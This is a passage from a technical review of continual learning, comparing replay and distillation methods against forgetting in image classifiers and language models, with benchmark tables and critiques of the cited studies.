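| Tiny ImageNet, 10 stages | 53.1 | 54.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 stages | 59.7 | 59.1 |

The gains are modest and disappear in the last test, and they depend on altering the selected new images. On ImageNet-100 with the full classifier, adding these images to the distillation without altering them lowered final accuracy by 1.6 points.

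Popp and colleagues use an image generator to find gaps in what the student has learned. Their method, ConfiG, starts from a real photograph and adjusts the generated image so that the teacher is confident of the correct class but the student isn't. For the student trained on young blonde women, it might produce a woman with brown hair. On average, the generated images replace half of the real ones during training. The method improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups in both the face and bird datasets.

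ConfiG relies on a teacher that classifies the generated images correctly. This is a reasonable assumption for a large pre-trained model but a riskier one for a small continual learner with narrow knowledge. The generator must also be able to generate images of the old classes, which is easier for everyday objects than for hospital scans.

Real exemplars avoid this difficulty, and the experiment with toy vehicles showed that they help distillation even without their labels. They also add old data to the batches used to compute the student's normalisation statistics. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore expect that a network with enough exemplars may not need teacher adaptation.

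## What replay and distillation each add when combined

Many class-incremental methods keep exemplars, which are stored images from old classes, and also distil from the old network, which supplies detailed targets for those images. In most direct comparisons, adding replay to distillation helps far more than the reverse, even though the two defences seem to suit each other.

### How iCaRL combines them

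iCaRL, the method by Rebuffi and colleagues, set the pattern for later combinations. When new classes arrive, the trainer takes four steps:

1. Put the new images and the exemplars into one training set.
2. Run the old network over the whole set and record its sigmoid score for every old class.
3. Train all the layers on the recorded scores for the old classes and the labels for the new ones.
4. Choose exemplars for the new classes by herding and shorten the old lists to make room.

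The loss for each image $x$ in the third step is

$$L(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{new}} \ell\big(t_y, g_y(x)\big) + \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{old}} \ell\big(q_y, g_y(x)\big), \qquad \ell(t, g) = -t \log g - (1-t)\log(1-g)$$

Here $g_y(x)$ is the student's score for class $y$ and $q_y$ is the recorded score. The target $t_y$ is 1 if the image belongs to new class $y$ and 0 otherwise. The invented example below shows the targets when a network that knows cats and dogs learns cows.

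| Image | Target for cat | Target for dog | Target for cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a cow | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Exemplar of a cat | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Exemplar of a cat that the old network took for a dog | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training on the exemplars teaches the network to tell a cat from a cow, which distillation on new images can't do. But the loss never uses the exemplars' labels, so in the third row the student learns to repeat the teacher's mistake, although the trainer has the correct label.

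iCaRL uses these scores only for training and classifies by nearest prototype. The exemplars give good enough prototypes for this. With ten classes per stage on CIFAR-100, averaging all the training images instead of the exemplars raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

### Separating iCaRL's parts

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested versions of iCaRL with parts removed. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent. All versions with replay had 2,000 exemplars. LwF.MC adapts Learning without Forgetting to class-incremental learning and uses distillation but no exemplars.

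| Classes per stage | Full iCaRL | Replay and distillation, final layer | Replay and prototypes | Replay, final layer | LwF.MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

With ten classes per stage, adding exemplars to distillation raises accuracy by 14.9 points, from 44.4% to 59.3%. Adding distillation to exemplars raises accuracy by 1.2 points if the final layer makes the predictions and by 4.2 points if prototypes do. This suggests that distillation improved the features more than it improved the final layer.

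With two classes per stage, distillation lowers the final layer's accuracy from 57.0% to 36.6%. The drop nearly disappears when prototypes replace the final layer as the classifier, so the features must have survived. One likely reason for the drop is that each network takes its targets for the old classes from the previous network. Errors can build up over 49 updates, and the exemplars' labels never correct them.

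With 50 classes per stage, the network was updated only once after its initial training, and distillation without exemplars (64.5%) beat replay with an ordinary final layer (61.5%). Distillation did best in this setting, but replay was much more accurate than distillation when the classes were split across many small updates.

The methods also made different mistakes. After ten stages, a network with no defence assigned every test image to a class from the last stage. LwF.MC's predictions were also skewed towards recent classes, though less strongly, while iCaRL's were spread almost evenly across all classes.

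### Storing old outputs with old images

iCaRL distils on new images as well as exemplars. At the last of ten CIFAR-100 stages, the new images make up about 70% of the training set, so most of the distillation still takes place on images that don't show the old classes. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, distil on the exemplars alone.

Their method, Dark Experience Replay, shares the abbreviation DER with the unrelated method that keeps a network from every stage. It fills its buffer by reservoir sampling, and with each stored image it keeps the logits $z$ that the network produced at that moment. Later training compares these with the current logits $h(x)$ for the same image:

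$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha \, \| z - h(x) \|^2$$

A second version, DER++, adds the ordinary loss on the exemplars' labels, multiplied by a weight β. Setting both α and β to 0.5 worked reliably. The labels help when the data change suddenly, because some stored logits may date from when the network was still strongly biased towards earlier classes.

The method needs no frozen teacher or stage boundaries. Storing ten logits with each CIFAR-10 image adds 40 bytes to the image's 3,072. The recorded logits come from one crop of an image, while later training uses other crops. Buzzega and colleagues consider this useful because it teaches the network to give similar outputs for slightly different versions of an image.

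Distilling on old images avoids much of the gradient conflict that arises on new ones. If cats are an old class and cows a new one, the label on a cow photograph pushes the cat logit down, while squared-error distillation holds it in place. Dark Experience Replay distils only on stored images, so the cat logit can fall on cows and is protected only on stored cats, where the recorded logits usually agree with the label. In the error bound by Rannen Triki and colleagues, the terms that compare old images with new ones also become zero for these stored images, leaving only the teacher's error. Some conflict can remain because cats and cows share features. The loss also protects the network directly only on the images in the buffer.

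The table shows final class-incremental accuracy in per cent. The networks learned CIFAR-10 in five stages and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, in ten.

| Dataset | Buffer | Exemplars per class at the end | Plain replay | iCaRL | Dark Experience Replay | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 20 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 50 | 57.7 | 47.6 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
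| CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 512 | 82.5 | 55.1 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,120 | 26 | 27.4 | 14.1 | 36.7 | 39.0 |

The stored logits helped most with roughly 20 to 50 exemplars per class. With 512 per class, they added only 1.3 points to the accuracy of plain replay. Distillation without exemplars scored 19.6% on CIFAR-10, the same as no defence. When the network was given the stage, stored logits made little difference on CIFAR-10, and with the largest buffer they lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.4%.

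DER++ draws two batches from the buffer at each step, so part of its advantage over plain replay may come from extra computation. The simpler version draws only one batch, so it doesn't have this extra computation. *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023) also found that Dark Experience Replay beat plain replay when both used a buffer of 5,000 images.

The benefit depends on when the method records outputs. Function Distance Regularisation, an earlier method, also compares current and recorded outputs on old images, but it records them only at the end of each stage. With 500 exemplars on CIFAR-10, it reached 28.7% accuracy, far below plain replay. Buzzega and colleagues found that recording throughout training produced networks that were less overconfident and whose loss rose less when they added random noise to the weights. They suggest that this robustness to noise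 means later updates do less damage.

New networks trained on the buffers alone did better with the buffer that stored logits than with the one that stored labels, especially when the buffers were small. This fits the idea behind distillation that a network's full outputs describe an image better than the image's label does.

Stored logits become outdated as the network learns new classes. Logits recorded for a cat before the network learned cows contain nothing useful about how much that cat looks like a cow. *Class-Incremental Continual Learning into the eXtended DER-verse* (Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced X-DER, an extension of DER that adds this information to the stored logits later and prepares the network for future classes. In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022), X-DER beat DER++ in seven of eight results, by 2.4 to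 13.8 points.

Researchers still use and extend the original method. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) uses DER++ as a baseline for digits and chest X-rays, with both loss weights set to 0.5. *ProDER* (2025), a method for predicting faults in electricity grids, keeps the stored logits and adds a constraint on the features.

### The dispute over distillation with exemplars

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether distillation is worth adding to replay. In *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, Javed and Shafait credit iCaRL's success mainly to distillation on the exemplars. In their reimplementation of iCaRL, randomly chosen exemplars worked as well as those chosen by herding. When they replaced the sigmoids with a softmax at temperature 3 and added two CIFAR-100 classes per stage, the final layer reached 58.2% accuracy and the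 prototypes 57.8%, so the prototypes no longer had an advantage.

These tests show that iCaRL can work without herding and prototypes, but Javed and Shafait never removed distillation. The original ablation removed it, and replay with an ordinary final layer reached 57.0% with two classes per stage. The higher temperature corrected the harm that distillation had done to the final layer, but accuracy was only about a point higher than with replay alone, and the two figures come from different implementations.

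Belouadah and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested methods on ImageNet, faces, landmarks and CIFAR-100, with 10, 20 or 50 stages and buffers holding 0.5% to 2% of the training images. The table shows some of the results as top-5 accuracy, averaged over all stages but the first. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-ranked.

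| Dataset | Stages | Exemplars | iCaRL | iCaRL without distillation | Plain replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 20,000 | 79.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 5,000 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 5,000 | 45.0 | 69.0 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 1,000 | 66.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 250 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 250 | 35.4 | 55.9 | 54.8 |

iCaRL did better without distillation in all 20 of their tests. The size of the gap on CIFAR-100 is suspicious, though. Rebuffi and colleagues reported 64.1% with 2,000 exemplars when only the first answer counted, so 66.5% for the top five is surprisingly low, even with half as many exemplars. The versions with and without distillation also ran on different code. The tests are better evidence that replay can succeed without distillation than of how much harm distillation does.

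Other methods that use distillation did much better. BiC, which corrects recency bias, had the highest accuracy on all four datasets with ten stages and the largest buffer. But with 50 stages and 250 exemplars on CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell to 19.6%, while plain replay with a simple correction for class frequency reached 57.9%. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the fall to BiC's separate set of validation images becoming too small, which is a weakness of its bias correction rather than of distillation.

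Without exemplars, distillation raised top-5 accuracy on ImageNet in ten stages from 20.6% with no defence to 45.3% with LwF. By the last stage, however, LwF classified only 4.4% of old-class test images correctly. It labelled 61.7% as new classes and 33.8% as the wrong old class, the latter up from 6.8% after the first update. Belouadah and colleagues attribute this rise to mistakes that one teacher passes on to the next. Some increase was likely anyway, because the network had more old classes to confuse.

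Masana and colleagues found the same reversal when they added exemplars. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ten stages, in per cent.

| Training | No exemplars | 20 per class | 2,000 in total throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 10.1 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| With LwF | 30.2 | 27.2 | 30.8 |

Distillation raises accuracy by 20 points without exemplars but lowers it by about seven with them. The exemplars barely help LwF, which may partly reflect how Masana and colleagues chose the weight λ. They used De Lange and colleagues' method, which searches for the strongest acceptable protection against forgetting. This suits a network with no other defence but may set λ too high for one that also has replay. Learning without Memorizing, which distils attention maps as well as outputs, reached 37.4% with 2,000 exemplars, almost the same as plain replay.

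Several methods that combine replay with distillation beat plain replay in these tests, mostly because they also correct recency bias. On CIFAR-100, learned in five stages with 2,000 exemplars, plain replay reached 40.9% accuracy. End-to-End Incremental Learning, LUCIR and BiC, which use both distillation and a correction, reached 47.6%, 47.3% and 45.7%. IL2M, which corrects the scores without distillation, reached 45.6%. Comparing a complete method with plain replay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

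The studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of distillation. LwF and iCaRL also match the teacher's outputs on new images, where those outputs can conflict with the new labels, while Dark Experience Replay matches recorded outputs only on old images. This could explain why Dark Experience Replay improves on plain replay while adding LwF makes it worse. No experiment here isolates the effect of the choice of images, because the methods also differ in their losses and in when they record the outputs. Buffer size also matters, and so does computing time, since distillation did worse than plain sampling in the compute-budget study. A trainer who already has exemplars can first run the same method with the distillation weight set to zero to check whether adding a teacher is worthwhile.

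### Forgetting in the features and in the final layer

A defence can maintain accuracy by preserving the features or by only keeping the final layer matched to them as they change. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but a linear probe does, because it tests the frozen features with a newly trained classifier.

Several studies from 2022 and 2023 used linear probes and concluded that features hardly forget. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, dispute this. They argue that forgetting should be measured against what the network gained from the task:

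$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}$$

Suppose a network learns to tell five kinds of animal apart. The invented numbers below show how the two ways of measuring differ.

| Measured with | Before the task | Just after | Later | Points lost | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
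| The network's own final layer | 20 | 75 | 26 | 49 | 89% |
| A linear probe | 60 | 75 | 62 | 13 | 87% |

The probe loses far fewer points, but it had also gained fewer from the task, because features from earlier tasks already gave it 60% accuracy. Hess and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network with no defence against forgetting on 19 tasks of five Mini-ImageNet classes each. For all but the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from a task, much as the final layer did.

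The first tasks seemed to be an exception. To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained the network again on the same sequence but left out one task. By the end, its features worked almost as well for the missing task as the features of the network that had trained on it. The apparent memory of the early tasks was mostly knowledge that the network could also learn from the other tasks.

They then tested whether feature forgetting affects later learning. They saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the features of all the copies together. The copies never change, so this ensemble cannot forget. The ensemble did substantially better than the single network on a task that none of the copies had trained on, so losing old features also slows the growth of generally useful ones.

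### Learning from old and new data together

In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, a 2026 study, Hess, Jha and colleagues used a similar ensemble to test whether a network that forgot nothing would match joint training. They divided each dataset at random into four equal chunks, so that every chunk contained all the classes in similar proportions. After each chunk, they trained a linear probe on the whole dataset. This design keeps differences in the final layer, recency bias and shifts between stages out of the comparison.

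They compared four ways of training the feature extractor:

- Sequential training uses one chunk after another, with no defence.
- The ensemble saves a copy of that network after each chunk and combines the copies' features.
- Incremental joint training continues from the previous network but uses all the data so far.
- Joint training starts from scratch on everything.

The difference between sequential training and the ensemble measures forgetting. The ensemble keeps everything its copies learned, so Hess, Jha and colleagues attribute its remaining gap to incremental joint training to a lack of co-observation, their term for learning from old and new data at the same time. The difference between the two kinds of joint training measures lost plasticity. On CIFAR-100, sequential training reached 64.6%, the ensemble 70.4%, incremental joint training 74.3% and the other kind of joint training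 75.2%. Forgetting therefore accounted for 5.8 points, the lack of co-observation for 3.9 and lost plasticity for 0.9.

In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. The ensemble did better than sequential training but worse than joint training. The copies in the ensemble had learned about odd digits and about noise separately, and combining their features afterwards worked less well than learning both together.

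The main tests of replay and distillation used ImageNet-100. They covered ordinary training with labels and two methods that learn features without labels. Barlow Twins trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of an image, and I-JEPA trains it to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. The distillation method was LwF for training with labels and CaSSLe, a form of feature distillation, for Barlow Twins. The table gives the percentage probe accuracy after the fourth chunk.

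| Training | With labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no defence | 78.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| Replay, 3% of the data | 79.4 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| Replay, 15% | 80.6 | 71.6 | 56.6 |
| Replay, 30% | 81.3 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Distillation | 79.9 | 72.1 | – |
| Ensemble | 80.6 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Incremental joint training | 82.8 | 73.5 | 62.6 |
| Joint training from scratch | 83.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 |

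With labels, replaying 15% of the data matched the ensemble, and distillation came close. Replaying 3% fell short of the ensemble, although buffers of that size can raise ordinary accuracy a great deal. Replaying 30% beat the ensemble, which forgets nothing. All the methods took the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the gain.

Hess, Jha and colleagues conclude that replay prevents forgetting and also improves the features a network learns. A network trained on one chunk of data tends to learn simple features that work well enough on that chunk. When a batch mixes old and new images, the network has to find features that suit both. In their view, distillation can only preserve old knowledge, because a teacher cannot pass on features it never learned.

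The results vary more between training methods than the study's conclusion suggests. According to the study, 30% replay closes half the remaining gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. After the fourth chunk, it closes about a third of the gap when training uses labels, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA, where the gain is well within the variation between runs. With I-JEPA, 15% replay is three points below the ensemble. With Barlow Twins, distillation does better than both the ensemble and 15% replay, which is hard to explain if distillation only preserves what the network had already learned.

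The buffers were also large. The biggest kept 12,500 images from each chunk, about 40% of the chunk, and held 30% of the whole dataset by the last stage. A typical research buffer of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images holds 4% of the training set. With a buffer that small, replay may do little to restore co-observation, and most of its benefit probably comes from preventing forgetting and keeping the final layer balanced.

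The ensemble is also an imperfect control, because its copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained. Each later copy therefore started with weaker features than an ideal learner would have had. Hess, Jha and colleagues tested the effect of this by building the ensemble from networks trained with distillation. The results improved slightly with Barlow Twins and not at all with labels, so this problem probably explains little of the gap. Compressing the ensemble's features to the size of a single network's changed its scores after the fourth chunk by at most one point. With labels, the gap also persisted when they divided the data into 8 or 12 chunks.

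Overfitting is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Each copy in the ensemble either trained many times on a quarter of the images or built on a network that had, while joint training used a more varied set. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of overfitting from that of failing to learn features shared between chunks, and replay would reduce both problems.

The experiment is easier to interpret because it has no distribution shift, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in class-incremental learning, where the network also has to separate classes from different stages. The datasets and networks were of moderate size, and all training started from scratch. Hess, Jha and colleagues expect co-observation to matter less when a pre-trained network needs only small adjustments, and more when continued pre-training changes its features substantially.

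## Replay and distillation in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text, so it can also generate new text of that kind. The old model can therefore supply both the inputs for replay and the targets for distillation. These inputs are far more realistic than the random patterns that Robins used. An image classifier can't generate images, so replay requires stored images or a separate generator.

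### Replaying text that the old model writes

Marek and colleagues use a very simple version, called self-generated replay. Before an update, they freeze a copy of the model and let it write text, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. The loss during the update is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the next-token loss, meaning the ordinary cross-entropy loss for predicting each token of the new text. They tested two versions of $L_{\text{replay}}$. One is the same next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's probabilities $p_i$ and the student's probabilities $q_i$ at each position:

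$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. Using it as a training loss amounts to label distillation at temperature 1, on text that resembles the old data instead of on new data.

If the old model wrote the text, the two versions have the same gradient on average. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities that the old model and the student give to a whole text $x$. The divergence between them is

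$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)]$$

where both averages are over texts written by the old model. The first term doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it has no gradient. The second is the student's average next-token loss on those texts.

The two losses still behave differently on any single token. Suppose the old model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, A, B and C, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows each loss's gradient with respect to each of the student's logits. A negative gradient raises the logit.

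| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Next-token loss, if the old model wrote A (70% of the time) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Next-token loss, if it wrote B (20%) | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Next-token loss, if it wrote C (10%) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Average next-token loss | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The next-token gradients average out to the KL gradient, but each one is much larger and may point in the wrong direction. They also change the weights of a student that still matches the old model perfectly, even though the KL gradient is zero in that case. This noise matters with small batches, and Marek and colleagues attribute the poorer results of next-token training on self-generated text to it.

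### Tests on arithmetic, mathematics and Verilog

The small model that forgot addition while learning to reverse and sort digits kept all its skills when it replayed examples it had generated itself. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated problems and answers from the earlier tasks, and these looked exactly like the original training data.

For a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the web text. The KL penalty, with λ = 10, led to the least forgetting, and text written by the model worked as well as the real training text. Next-token replay was only slightly worse. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It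 learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more, so limiting the number of trainable weights did not protect the old abilities.

Chat models are harder to sample from. Developers usually train them only on the assistant's side of conversations, so they may be poor at generating users' questions, and nobody has a list of prompts that covers everything a model has learned. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, with only the marker that opens every document. It generated text resembling its pre-training data, including the start of a report on a clinical trial, an article about the origins of Cinderella and some Python code.

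They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so the researchers compared self-generated text with a substitute, the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Next-token training on the substitute data caused more forgetting than using no replay.

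The three-token example shows how this can happen. Suppose the student still matches the old model, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but in the substitute text the three tokens follow 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The next-token gradients then average 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so training pulls the student away from the old model and toward the substitute text's distribution, even though the student has forgotten nothing. The KL gradient is zero because its targets are the old model's probabilities, regardless of where the text came from.

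### Comparing stored text, generated text and soft targets

Self-generated replay changes both who writes the text and what the student has to match. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*. Their method stores some of the old prompts but none of the answers. At each update, the old model answers the prompts again, and the student learns to match the old model's probabilities throughout those answers.

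The main comparison used a 219-million-parameter masked-diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in an answer instead of always predicting the next one. The model learned one small set of facts and then another. In "hard" replay, the student trained on the tokens the old model had written, and in "soft" replay, it learned to match the old model's full probabilities on the same answers. Lower numbers are better in every column.

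| Replay | Average loss on both tasks | Rise in loss on the old task | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored original answers | 0.336 | 0.078 | 0.429 |
| Generated answers, hard targets | 0.291 | 0.085 | 0.332 |
| Generated answers, soft targets | 0.237 | −0.006 | 0.314 |

Soft targets removed the forgetting that remained with hard ones, and the student learned the new task at least as well. This agrees with the advantage Marek and colleagues found for the KL penalty. Generated answers did slightly better than stored ones on average, but the results for stored answers varied so much between runs that the two may be equally good.

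Over four tasks, soft replay with 64 stored prompts for each old task reduced the final average loss from 2.93 to 1.11 in one task order and from 2.17 to 0.89 in the reverse order. Joint training reached 0.81. When the tasks used ordinary instructions instead of invented facts, replacing hard targets with soft ones lowered the average loss from 3.97 to 3.59 for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, but only from 2.286 to 2.281 for the masked-diffusion model.

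A lower loss did not always mean that the model had kept a skill. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then on summarising and creative writing. The first two columns after the model's name show the percentage of problems solved with no defence, and the third shows the percentage solved with soft replay. The last two show how often the final answer kept the required format.

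| Model | Just after GSM8K | At the end, no defence | At the end, soft replay | Format kept, no defence | Format kept, soft replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 0.3 | 89.4 |

The models retained the answer format but were no better at finding the answer, and the larger one was worse. Sixty-four prompts may be enough to preserve a format that every answer shares but too few to preserve the reasoning, which differs from problem to problem. By contrast, in an archived run that Li and colleagues list separately, soft replay kept a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 74.3%, compared with 8.4% without it. It is unclear whether model size or some other difference in the set-up explains this.

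In another test on eight varied tasks, soft replay averaged 64.5 points, compared with 62.6 for replay of stored examples and 59.7 for no defence. Soft replay's lead over stored replay is smaller than the spread between the three runs of each method, and stored replay kept only 50 old examples in total.

Soft replay also depends on the quality and coverage of the old model's outputs. If the old model has forgotten something, the student can't recover it from that model's answers. If no stored prompt uses an old skill, nothing in the loss directly protects that skill. This lack of coverage is a milder form of the problem that image classifiers have when distillation images don't resemble the old classes.

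### When the model has no room left

A penalty can preserve old predictions only if the network has capacity left for new ones. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores two to four bits per parameter. The English–Spanish model that ran out of capacity had 6 million parameters, so it could store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They had trained it on 100 billion tokens.

They tested the explanation in two ways. In one experiment, they fixed the model's size and varied how long it trained before the update. In the other, they trained models of different sizes to the same loss, so that the larger ones had used less of their capacity. In both, they fine-tuned each model on Spanish with KL penalties of different strengths, until it reached a target loss or had gone through the data 100 times.

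Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot much of its English. With a strong penalty, models with spare capacity learned Spanish and kept their English, while small or heavily trained models never reached the target. So if no value of λ gives acceptable results on both old and new text, even with more training steps, the model probably lacks capacity, and a larger one will help more than better replay data.

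The experiment on mathematical text gave a similar result over a range of model sizes. With or without replay, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had the same initial loss, but adding replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

Capacity matters in practice because developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, sometimes on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. However, nearly all of these tests used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. Only the Verilog experiment used a model close in size to those people use, with about a billion parameters, and the penalty still worked there.

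Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it slows training. In the English–Spanish tests, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and below a certain rate, lowering it further hardly reduced forgetting. With replay, the model could train at a high rate without forgetting much, and it reached the target loss sooner even though it also had to process the replayed text.

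Replay added little compute to each step in most of these experiments because the replay batch was a quarter of the size of the batch of new data. With a live teacher, a replay batch of this size adds about a third to the compute of each step, and generating the replay text takes additional compute.

### Replay on demand in continued pre-training

Continued pre-training adapts a general model to a field or language by training it on billions of tokens of raw text. Developers who have suitable old text usually mix in a fixed share of it, which they must choose before they know what the model will forget. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the share according to the model's current losses.

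At each step, the trainer draws twice as many candidate texts as the batch can hold, half of them new and half old. Each candidate's score is the model's current loss on it minus a reference loss. For an old text, the reference is the loss of the original model, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. For a new text, the reference is the loss of a specialist, a copy already trained on the new material alone, so the score measures how much the model still has to learn. The highest-scoring half of the candidates become the next batch.

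The invented example below shows four candidates competing for two places while a model learns German.

| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forum post | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| English encyclopaedia page | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| German news article | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | No |
| Page of a maths textbook | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | No |

At the start, the model is identical to the original, so every old text scores zero and training uses almost only new text. As the model forgets and the new material gets easier, training uses more old text, which made up 19% to 32% of the batches by the end. In the German runs with Nemotron-12B, an open model from Nvidia, the kinds of web text that the model was most likely to forget appeared up to 2.1 times as often as in the replay pool, while maths textbooks appeared less often.

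The table compares replay on demand with fixed shares of replay after about 12 billion tokens of training. It includes Nemotron-12B trained on legal text, with replay from its own pre-training data, and Qwen3.5-9B trained on German. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training data, so the Qwen runs replayed Nemotron's. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy, in points, on tests of general ability.

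| Model and new text | Replay share | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on general text | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-12B, legal | None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Nemotron-12B, legal | Fixed 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron-12B, legal | Fixed 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Nemotron-12B, legal | Fixed 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Nemotron-12B, legal | On demand (21%) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
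| Qwen3.5-9B, German | None | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, German | Fixed 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, German | Fixed 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, German | On demand (16%) | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Using any replay at all helps far more than choosing between these schemes. Thede and colleagues emphasise that replay on demand cut the rise in general loss by 43% for the legal model, but the baseline for that figure is a fixed replay share of 10%. Compared with a fixed share of 20%, which is close to what replay on demand used, the cut was 13%. Replay on demand had a clearer advantage when Nemotron learned German, where a replay share of 24% matched the retention of a fixed 32% share and the model learned German better.

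With substitute data, replay on demand kept the general loss low, but accuracy fell more than with replay fixed at 17%, mainly in reasoning and mathematics. Thede and colleagues attribute this to the score, since a rising loss on Nemotron's data is only a rough sign of which of Qwen's abilities are declining.

The Qwen results also seem to conflict with the Verilog experiment, since ordinary next-token training on another model's data prevented much of the forgetting in Qwen. But training on twelve billion tokens of German caused more forgetting than a short training run on Verilog, so there was more for even imperfect replay to prevent. Raw documents may also work less well as replay data for a chat model like the one in the Verilog test, which developers have trained away from writing plain documents. A KL penalty avoids this risk but requires running the old model as a teacher.

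Replay on demand removes the need to guess a replay share, but it requires extra compute. If a forward pass takes one unit, training on a text takes three, and scoring two candidates for every text in the batch adds two. Recording the reference losses adds up to two more, and training the specialist takes another complete run. The total is eight to ten units per training text, about the same as trying three fixed shares and keeping the best. Using a smaller model to select the texts reduces the compute. When Qwen3.5-35B trained on the sequence of batches that a 4-billion-parameter model had chosen, it lost 5.0 points of accuracy, compared with 4.4 for a fixed share of 32% and 9.1 with no replay.

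### Models that teach themselves from a demonstration

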